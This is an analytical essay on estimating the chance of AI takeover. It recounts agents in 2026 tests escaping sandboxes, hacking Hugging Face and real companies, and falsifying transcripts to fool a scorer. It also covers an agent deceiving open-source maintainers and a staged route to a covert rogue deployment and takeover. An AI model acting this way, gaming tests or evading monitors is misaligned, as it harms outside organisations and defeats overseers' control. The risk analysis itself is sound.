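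The figures also predate much of what AI agents can now do. Carlsmith chose his credences in 2021, and the reviewers and superforecasters finished by 2023. If possibility and incentives were both certain by today and everyone kept their other credences, Carlsmith's total would rise to 9.9% and the superforecasters' to only 0.29%, widening the gap from about 25-fold to 34-fold. Disempowerment and catastrophe would account for 42% of the remaining reduction in Carlsmith's total, up from 33%. Progress in AI can settle the early premises without anyone learning more about the later ones, which makes the final number depend more on steps that nobody has tested.

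## What happened in the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026?

In July 2026, three years after the superforecasters gave their final estimates, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in their own tests had attacked real organizations or people. A British project has also collected reports, going back to October 2025, from users whose AI systems acted against their wishes in ordinary use.

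### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data proving it had succeeded. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. METR, which investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task.

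About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it. For the test, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block its models from carrying out cyberattacks.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed sandbox. But the sandboxes all got their software from the same internal server, and agents found they could leave each other messages there. This dates back to May, according to OpenAI's technical report.

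| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | One left a note asking for a missing file, and others found it and added their own | Nothing reported |
| May 26 | Reached the internet, partly with the help of the notes | An internal team saw some of the activity |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the server | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
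| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline, revoked credentials and added restrictions |
| July 7–9 | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 10–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19–20 | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

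When the tests restarted, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

### What the agents wanted

Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read the transcript of each run and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

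The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents.

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped Hugging Face had records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. By the next afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. METR found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help other agents.

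In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for solutions to the test. METR's later explanation is better supported, because it draws on the agents' messages to one another and because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Under both explanations, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

The same worry about the scorer led some agents to falsify their own transcripts. They developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, or about 7%. All of these cases were small tests of the technique. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". In the reasoning METR saw, the agents meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. METR can't rule out that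 it missed more careful falsification, which would have been harder to detect.

### How it ended, and the damage

The attack slowed sharply on July 12. Many agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, and the agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended then.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and removed the agents' access. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16, before the company knew which model was responsible. On July 20, while investigating an alert about its own network, OpenAI found that credentials its agents had collected were the ones Hugging Face had reported stolen. OpenAI then shut down ExploitGym, began rebuilding the affected systems and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the research model.

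At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production machines, obtained administrator-level access to a computer cluster, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, or with its own published software. It fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

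When Hugging Face staff investigating the attack asked commercial AI models to analyze it, the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company instead used an open model on its own machines and reconstructed the attack within hours from more than 17,000 recorded events.

### Limits of the outside investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their review to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The messages in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on July 19 were out of scope, so the public account of those events comes from OpenAI alone. They also did not examine how training had produced the behavior, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

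OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, nothing OpenAI redacted was important to its conclusions. One acknowledged redaction concerns how the research model was trained and used. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its judgment calls about drafting and redaction.

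Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read them, and then spot-checked its work. It made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. It also often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

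These limits matter less for the figures on agents and messages, which come largely from stored records. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Their impressions of what the agents wanted are less reliable, because they depended heavily on which passages GPT-5.6 Sol selected and how it summarized them.

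### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to three real organizations' systems in six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environments, had left the internet connection open.

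In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but it didn't stop.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if this were the real internet. It then convinced itself it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026.

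In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organizations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as apparently focused on their assigned tests.

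Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment failures, which were motivated reasoning about whether the systems were real and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The later description fits the evidence better, because a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that the company was real. In two of the runs, however, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

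Anthropic also tested a possible cause by training a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model without this training misbehaved less. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behavior, but not that it caused the real incidents.

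Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* mentions a similar case at Meta, which announced that an agent had exploited a flaw in another company's service to gain unauthorized access to servers.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI, which tests models for the British government, had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and July 28, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. This happened in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These percentages are only a rough guide to how the models differ, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

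In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the challenge. It researched the project's maintainers, emailed them under false names and created a second account to vouch for the code. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. A maintainer rejected the code. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

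Some of the prompts were misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

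Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. They had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the common failure in the OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI cases was a lack of monitoring. That is only partly true of OpenAI. Its monitoring raised alerts in late June and early July, but staff let the first test continue and restarted testing two days after the second alert.

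### Reports from ordinary use

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for AI misbehavior outside tests. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organization in London, runs it with funding from AISI, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Its method comes from *Scheming in the wild* (2026), in which Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched the social network X for posts about AI systems deceiving or disobeying people. They collected only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, since these might contain a transcript.

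The search found about 3.4 million posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. A language model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these on a scale up to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behavior, and that explanation had to fit the evidence better than an innocent one. In total, 895 posts scored at least 5, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents. About three quarters of these incidents scored exactly 5, one scored 8, and none scored 9.

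In the highest-scoring incident, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used piece of software rejected an agent's proposed code. The agent responded by publishing a blog post attacking him. Another agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Most of the harm in the collection was minor or easy to reverse, but some users lost data permanently.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, so increased discussion of the subject does not explain the whole rise. But the count could also have risen because users became more likely to post convincing evidence or because more people used agents, even if each agent was no more likely to misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use or greater attention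 could explain some of the increase.

The Observatory probably misses most incidents, because someone has to notice the behavior and post about it on X. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. An AI system that successfully hid what it had done wouldn't appear in the data.

0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2026) reports 306 incidents in July 2026, up 94% from June. News of the Hugging Face attack may have encouraged more people to post that month. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, compared with 10.0 in the last month of the earlier study. If the Observatory counted the same way both times, incidents in July returned to the level of February and March and did not reach a new high.

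| Incident | Scale | Motive | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack | To pass a benchmark by fooling its scorer | Hugging Face found the intrusion within days, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on July 20 | Both companies rebuilt systems, and OpenAI shut down the research model |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Six of 141,006 runs, affecting three organizations | To capture the flag in a hacking exercise | Anthropic's own review in late July | Anthropic paused its tests and began helping two of the organizations with repairs |
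| AISI, July 2026 | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | To solve a hacking challenge | General security monitoring, on the fourth day | AISI ended the runs within an hour and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there |
| Loss of Control Observatory, from October 2025 | 698 incidents in the first five months, and 306 in July 2026 | Varied, and often hard to judge from a screenshot | Users noticed and posted on X | Users could reverse most of the harm, but lost some data permanently |

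## Should a contained incident change the estimated chance of a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in August 2026 that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was measuring from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ways to cheat.

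Cotra's 50% describes how far the incident went toward a takeover, not the probability of one. It reflects how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their goal was and how far they went to deceive. Someone halfway up a mountain doesn't necessarily have an even chance of reaching the top, because the second half may be much harder. Cotra expected that by about February 2027, leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. She didn't predict a takeover within months, though she thought one could plausibly follow from such a deployment.

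### The route through an AI company

Cotra describes the route at length in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*. The route begins with perhaps 100 to 10,000 agents that no person launched, using too little of the company's computing power for anyone to notice easily.

| Step | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents work together against their developers' wishes | Shown |
| They gain control of machines inside the AI company | Shown, according to OpenAI |
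| They launch new agents that nobody knows about and keep them running | Not shown at OpenAI, though at Hugging Face they built a fleet of processes that restarted itself across 11 machines |
| They disable or mislead the company's monitoring | Partly shown, since they falsified transcripts, but to fool an automated scorer |
| They bring newer models into the group | Partly shown, since agents running on a different model found an old message board and built on its contents |
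| The company hands over its work to the compromised systems, which come to control it and its future models | Not shown |
| Governments and armies depend on those systems, which seize power | Not shown |

The agents had fixed budgets, and Cotra thinks they lacked the permissions to launch more agents in the period she studied. She expects that if one had found an easy way to do it, it would have posted the method to the message board and the others would have used it.

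Cotra's most reassuring finding was that the agents barely thought about people. After gaining administrator access on July 19, they were so conspicuous that OpenAI's security staff quickly shut them down. But she suspects this inattention was specific to the setup. The agents planned their projects around a paper that described an automated scorer, and if it had described human reviewers, they might have put the same effort into fooling humans. Researchers could test this by rerunning the exercise with a different paper, but OpenAI has shut down and encrypted the main model. Cotra thinks researchers should be allowed to study it under tighter security.

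There are also reasons to think the remaining steps are harder. Agents would have to stay hidden for months from people looking for them, and METR assessed AI companies' internal agents earlier in 2026 and found them much weaker at stealth and strategic judgment than at engineering. The last two steps depend largely on what companies and governments choose to hand over, and the agents' conduct in July is no evidence about those choices.

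### Rebellion, or a door left open?

Experts disagreed about whether the system had gone rogue. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor: "It was asked to do something, and it did it. It's not gone rogue." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, replies in the same article that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. He would call the system rogue because it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but he does not mean that it had developed malicious goals.

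Woodward is right that the agents were trying to pass a test, but instrumental convergence does not require agents to desire power. An agent that takes over other people's computers to pass a test has still taken them over. Cotra also saw the agents gathering general-purpose resources that would help with many of their projects.

Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". She says OpenAI turned off its own safeguards, configured its containment badly and then described the failure in a way that advertised how capable its models were. Klonick wants mandatory incident reporting, independent audits and liability rules. She also grants that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, since they had warned about this kind of event for years.

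Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack they recognized as unethical. METR published that finding four weeks after Klonick wrote. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) takes a position in between, which seems the fairest reading of the evidence so far. It argues that known methods of control would have prevented this attack, but that controlling more capable agents will take further research.

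Another reason for caution about seeing the attack as a step toward takeover is that OpenAI may have given some of the models no alignment training, in which case their behavior doesn't show that such training fails. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, suspects this happened. This is a guess, and about 5% of the agents ran on a publicly available model that presumably had received alignment training.

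The other caution is about how the agents are described. The neuroscientist Anil Seth complains that humanlike descriptions, such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's "secret AI civilizations", mislead readers, and Marcus (2026) agrees in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Cotra defends such descriptions by comparing them to talk about what Microsoft wants, which helps people predict what Microsoft will do. The calculations below use only what the agents did, so the choice of description doesn't affect the results.

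### How far should one incident move a probability?

Bayes' rule gives the answer for anyone who can say how likely the incident was under each view of the danger. Let H be the hypothesis that AI misbehavior will eventually escalate beyond people's ability to contain it, and E the incident:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

Suppose someone gives escalation a prior probability of 10%, and thinks an incident like this was 90% likely if escalation is coming and 60% likely if it isn't. Out of 1,000 worlds, 100 are heading for escalation, and 90 of those have the incident. Of the other 900, 540 also have it. So 630 worlds have the incident, and 90 of them, or 14%, are heading for escalation.

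If the incident was only 20% likely without escalation, it occurs in 180 of the 900 safer worlds, and the estimate becomes 90 out of 270, or 33%. Most of the argument between Cotra and her critics can be described as a disagreement about how likely the incident was without escalation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from a term for accidents that complicated, tightly connected systems can be expected to produce sooner or later. If careless companies would produce such attacks in nearly any world, the incident is little evidence about takeover, and someone who thinks the attack was 90% likely either way should stay at 10%.

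The answer also depends on how much detail goes into E. "An agent broke out of a test somewhere" is weak evidence because companies run so many tests. If agents break out once in 100,000 runs, a million independent runs will almost certainly include a breakout. At one in 300,000, the chance is still 96%. More specific facts are better evidence, but the reassuring ones have to be included too. Suppose the agents' indifference to human oversight was 40% likely if escalation is coming and 80% likely if it isn't, whatever else they did. Adding that fact brings the 33% back down to 20%.

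People who change their minds after an incident should be able to say what they would have concluded without one. With the first set of numbers, a year with no such incident would have lowered the estimate from 10% to 2.7%. Someone who was already certain that an attack like this would happen learns nothing when it does. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten finds it hard to understand people who changed their views, because he thinks anyone who had read about AI risk should have expected something like it.

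Alexander also disagrees with people who took comfort from the limited damage. He argues that once we know a danger is real, we should rely on what we know about how it develops, not on how bad the first example was. A mild cough may be the first symptom of cancer, and the edge of a hurricane may bring only light rain. These comparisons work well for hacking, where people have seen severe attacks and AI systems keep improving. They work less well for takeover, because nobody has measured one, whereas meteorologists know that hurricanes get stronger toward the center from measuring many of them.

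### The ceiling in a premise chain

Even a dramatic incident may not change the overall estimate much if it is evidence about only one premise. In Carlsmith's argument, the July attack is most relevant to the premise about power-seeking, which he put at 65%. Raising that to 100% would increase his total only from 5.1% to 7.9%, and the attack doesn't justify 100% because the premise requires a trillion dollars of damage.

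| Change to the credences | Carlsmith's total | Superforecasters' total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 0.21% |
| Power-seeking becomes certain | 7.9% | 0.84% |
| Alignment difficulty and power-seeking become certain | 20% | 1.4% |
| The first four premises all become certain | 38% | 2.0% |
| Only disempowerment changes, with its odds multiplied by 4.5 | 9.6% | 0.80% |

Someone who shares the superforecasters' doubts about disempowerment and catastrophe can't reach an estimate above 2%, however many incidents there are, unless the incidents also change those doubts. The last row shows the result if they do, using the ratio from the second Bayesian example (90% divided by 20%). This raises Carlsmith's credence in disempowerment from 40% to 75% and the superforecasters' from 5% to 19%. For Carlsmith, the change adds more to the total than making power-seeking certain would.

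The best reason to treat the attack as evidence about disempowerment is that hundreds of agents cooperated without anyone arranging it. Carlsmith had listed coordination between copies of a system among his reasons to expect disempowerment. Import AI (2026) calls the attack a wake-up call because of this kind of coordination, and adds that humans have historically been very bad at it. Patel suggests that a population of near-identical agents lacks the checks that independent minds provide, so if one joins a conspiracy, the others probably will too.

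But these agents had nearly identical instructions and faced the same obstacle. Copies working for different owners on different tasks might have much less reason to cooperate. Their loyalty to each other was also limited. One agent started a series of experiments in which other agents risked their own results to learn about the scorer. When its turn came to run a riskier version, it decided the information wasn't worth endangering its own submission.

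An incident that makes misaligned AI look more dangerous could still lower the estimated chance of a takeover if it prompts people to act. After the attack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Alexander interprets a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most pessimistic reviewers of Carlsmith's report, as meaning that the letter raised Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points.

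### Reasoning from small events to large ones

Other fields have long had to estimate the chance of rare disasters from common mishaps. One of their methods, precursor analysis, is designed for incidents like this one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to calculate the chance that a real event at a reactor would have led to core damage. Suppose a plant loses outside power and its backup generators start normally. If the generators fail one time in 100, and the last cooling pump then fails one time in 50, the chance of core damage was 1 in 5,000. The commission counts an event as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million.

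The method needs a list of the remaining safeguards and a failure rate for each. The nuclear industry gets its failure rates from decades of records on pumps, valves and generators. For the July attack, analysts could list at least some of the safeguards, including Hugging Face's detection systems, OpenAI's alerts, the agents' limited budgets and their failure to hide, but they don't have the failure rates. METR is testing companies' monitoring by trying to get bad behavior past it, which could eventually supply some. But an agent might deliberately disable a monitor, unlike a power cut that a backup generator is built to handle, so a rate measured with one model may not hold for the next. The analysis also couldn't extend as far as disempowerment, because nobody can rate all the safeguards between a rogue deployment and control of the world.

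*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies another method from safety engineering, which models people and machines as a structure of controls and looks for ways those controls could fail. This would help analysts make a better list of possible failures, though they would still need to know how often each one happens.

Tail extrapolation uses the sizes of many past events. Engineers can estimate a thousand-year flood from a century of smaller ones by fitting a curve to the record and extending it. One common curve is the power law:

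P(SIZE > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest size that counts, and α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Suppose analysts have a record of AI incidents that each cost at least $1 million. If α is 1, one in a million of these would cost more than $1 trillion. If α is 0.5, one in a thousand would. After 1,000 incidents, the analysts would have a 0.1% chance of having seen a trillion-dollar disaster if α is 1, and would expect to have seen one if α is 0.5.

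To choose between those curves, analysts need many events measured on one scale and produced by a process that stays the same. They don't have such data for AI. The Loss of Control Observatory has collected hundreds of incidents, but it scores them mainly on how clearly they show misbehavior, not on how much harm they did. Developers replace their models every few months, so last year's incidents came from different systems than today's. A curve fitted to financial losses also doesn't cover disempowerment, which could be permanent and yet destroy very little.

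In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody, a ratio often drawn as an "accident pyramid". Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. That works only if small and large accidents have the same causes. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a panel reviewing the company's American refineries found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

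No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can calculate the ratio of small incidents to takeovers. A drop in small incidents could even be misleading. Cotra gives the example of a developer that discards every training run in which a monitor catches cheating and continues with the rest. The remaining runs include the cheating that the monitor missed, so training may reward agents for cheating undetectably. The developer would record fewer incidents while the risk of a serious one grew.

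### Warning indicators

Intelligence agencies have a method for deciding when scattered signs add up to a threat. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), applies it to AI. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviors that would in theory signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of them. The seven indicators are:

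- Scheming
- Manipulation of people
- Deception
- Self-preserving behavior
- Unauthorized acquisition of resources
- Goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new setting
- Drift, in which a system gradually becomes less aligned while in use

The report says researchers had documented all seven by February 2026. It defines warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work and large-scale harm occurs.

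The July attack is hard to place on this scale. Level 1 covers behavior seen only in research or controlled evaluations, and the agents were being evaluated. But they damaged another company's working systems, acquired credentials without permission and falsified records. Level 4 includes concealment, measurable harm and three or more indicators in a single case, but it also refers to widespread incidents in ordinary use. Level 5 doesn't fit, because the companies' corrective measures worked.

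The levels help decide who should respond and how urgently, but we can't use them to estimate how often a level 4 incident leads to level 5. Military analysts can choose their indicators by studying what happened before earlier invasions, but there are no earlier AI takeovers to study. A fall in the warning level could also mean either that agents were behaving better or that they were hiding more.

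### What recovery shows

Hugging Face and OpenAI both regained control of their systems, which is evidence that people can contain agents like these. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster, because the agents would have restarted if staff had deleted their processes one at a time. Staff could wipe the cluster because they still controlled the machines.

They didn't have to outlast a determined opponent, though, because the attack slowed when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR couldn't establish. The known cases are also a biased sample. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents attacked another company. Even if people contained ten out of ten similar incidents, the chance of failing to contain the next one could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation that gives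 an upper limit for clean test runs.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support their continuity hypothesis, because the agents' misbehavior became public while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. They also say they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Cotra worries that this may be the clearest warning anyone gets, because later agents will probably pay more attention to the people watching them. Both views predict what happened in July, so the attack doesn't favor either one. Later incidents will favor Kapoor and Narayanan if investigators keep finding misbehavior within days of its start, and Cotra if they discover rogue deployments that are already months old.

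The fact that no AI system has ever taken over is weak evidence against escalation, because the systems built so far may have had little chance of doing so. Suppose again that someone gives the escalation hypothesis a 10% chance, and that even if it is true, the systems built so far had only a 1% chance of taking over by now. The absence of a takeover then lowers their estimate from 10% to 9.9%.

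That exposure could begin soon. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that within a year AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government, if development doesn't slow. This forecast concerns what AI could do, not what it would try to do. Once such systems exist, each year without a takeover will be more informative. If the pessimistic view implied a 20% chance of takeover each year, five years without one would lower a 10% credence in that view to 3.5%. But this calculation assumes that systems that want power try to take it as soon as they can, and there would also be years without a takeover if a system were waiting for better odds.

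## How can likelihood be reported separately from confidence?

Bayes' rule shows how much an incident should change an initial estimate of 10%. But a reader who sees only the 10% can't tell whether it came from decades of records or an afternoon's thought. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have rules for reporting likelihood separately from the quality of the evidence.

### Two analysts who both say 5%

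Suppose two analysts each estimate a 5% chance of a serious accident at a factory next year, one from very few records and the other from many. Statisticians often model such beliefs with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It behaves like a record of *a* years with an accident and *b* years without one, and its average, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is the analyst's estimate.

| | Few records | Many records |
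|---|---|---|
| Model of the analyst's belief | Beta(1, 19) | Beta(50, 950) |
| Estimate | 5% | 5% |
| Range the analyst is 90% sure contains the true rate | 0.3% to 14.6% | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| Estimate after one more accident | 2/21 = 9.5% | 51/1,001 = 5.1% |
| Estimate after one more year without an accident | 1/21 = 4.8% | 50/1,001 = 5.0% |

Both analysts should accept the same odds on a bet about next year, but they should react very differently to an accident. The analyst with few records also has much more to gain from further research.

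An event like human disempowerment can happen at most once, so analysts cannot learn a yearly rate for it. They can still ask how far other evidence, such as a near miss, would move their estimate. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends reporting this. Someone whose best guess is 0.37 should report that number rather than "roughly 0.4", and add, for example, that an hour's thought might move it up or down by a factor of two.

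Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, use "responsiveness" to mean how much new information could change an estimate. They discuss the spring of 2011, when President Obama's advisers gave him chances from 30% or 40% up to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They imagine analysts telling him 70% in different situations. In one, the analysts have no new sources left, and further study might move the estimate only to 60% or 80%. In another, they have a 35% chance of confirming within a month that bin Laden is there, a 15% chance of ruling it out, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. The president has much more reason to wait in the second situation.

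In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" also covers the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. In an experiment with 223 national security professionals, all three affected how participants judged proposed operations.

For the disempowerment step, confidence is low in two senses, because the evidence is thin and reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave credences from 0.5% to 95%. Yet the estimates may not change much with new information, since eight weeks of debate barely moved the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Someone who hears "low confidence" and waits for better evidence may be waiting for evidence that nobody knows how to collect.

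### How climate scientists grade evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. According to the IPCC's *Annex A*, one working group's method in the fourth report relied mainly on likelihood, and another's on evidence and agreement. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all the working groups common rules.

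Likelihood has seven standard terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). To assess confidence, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rate agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high, but there is no fixed formula. A confidence level is not a probability, so scientists can have very high confidence that something is exceptionally unlikely.

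For example, the IPCC's 2013 report estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of long-run warming, the same range as in its 1990 report. The range alone doesn't reflect the extensive research done between the two reports, but a confidence level can.

Several of the rules would affect a premise chain:

- Authors should grade a finding separately from any other finding it depends on.
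- A single probability requires high or very high confidence.
- If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings and give no confidence level.
- "About as likely as not" must not stand in for a lack of knowledge.
- Authors should consider writing down their own assessments before a group discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

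That last warning is a reason to report both of the superforecasters' median estimates for disempowerment, 13.5% when they worked alone and 5% after they conferred.

*Confident, likely, or both* notes that nobody has updated the framework since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear.

### How American intelligence analysts do it

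American intelligence agencies have struggled for decades to report likelihood separately from confidence. According to a CIA history, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in January 1976 with printing percentages in two of its main product lines. The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2015. Like the IPCC, ODNI uses seven terms for likelihood, but it defines them differently.

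| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
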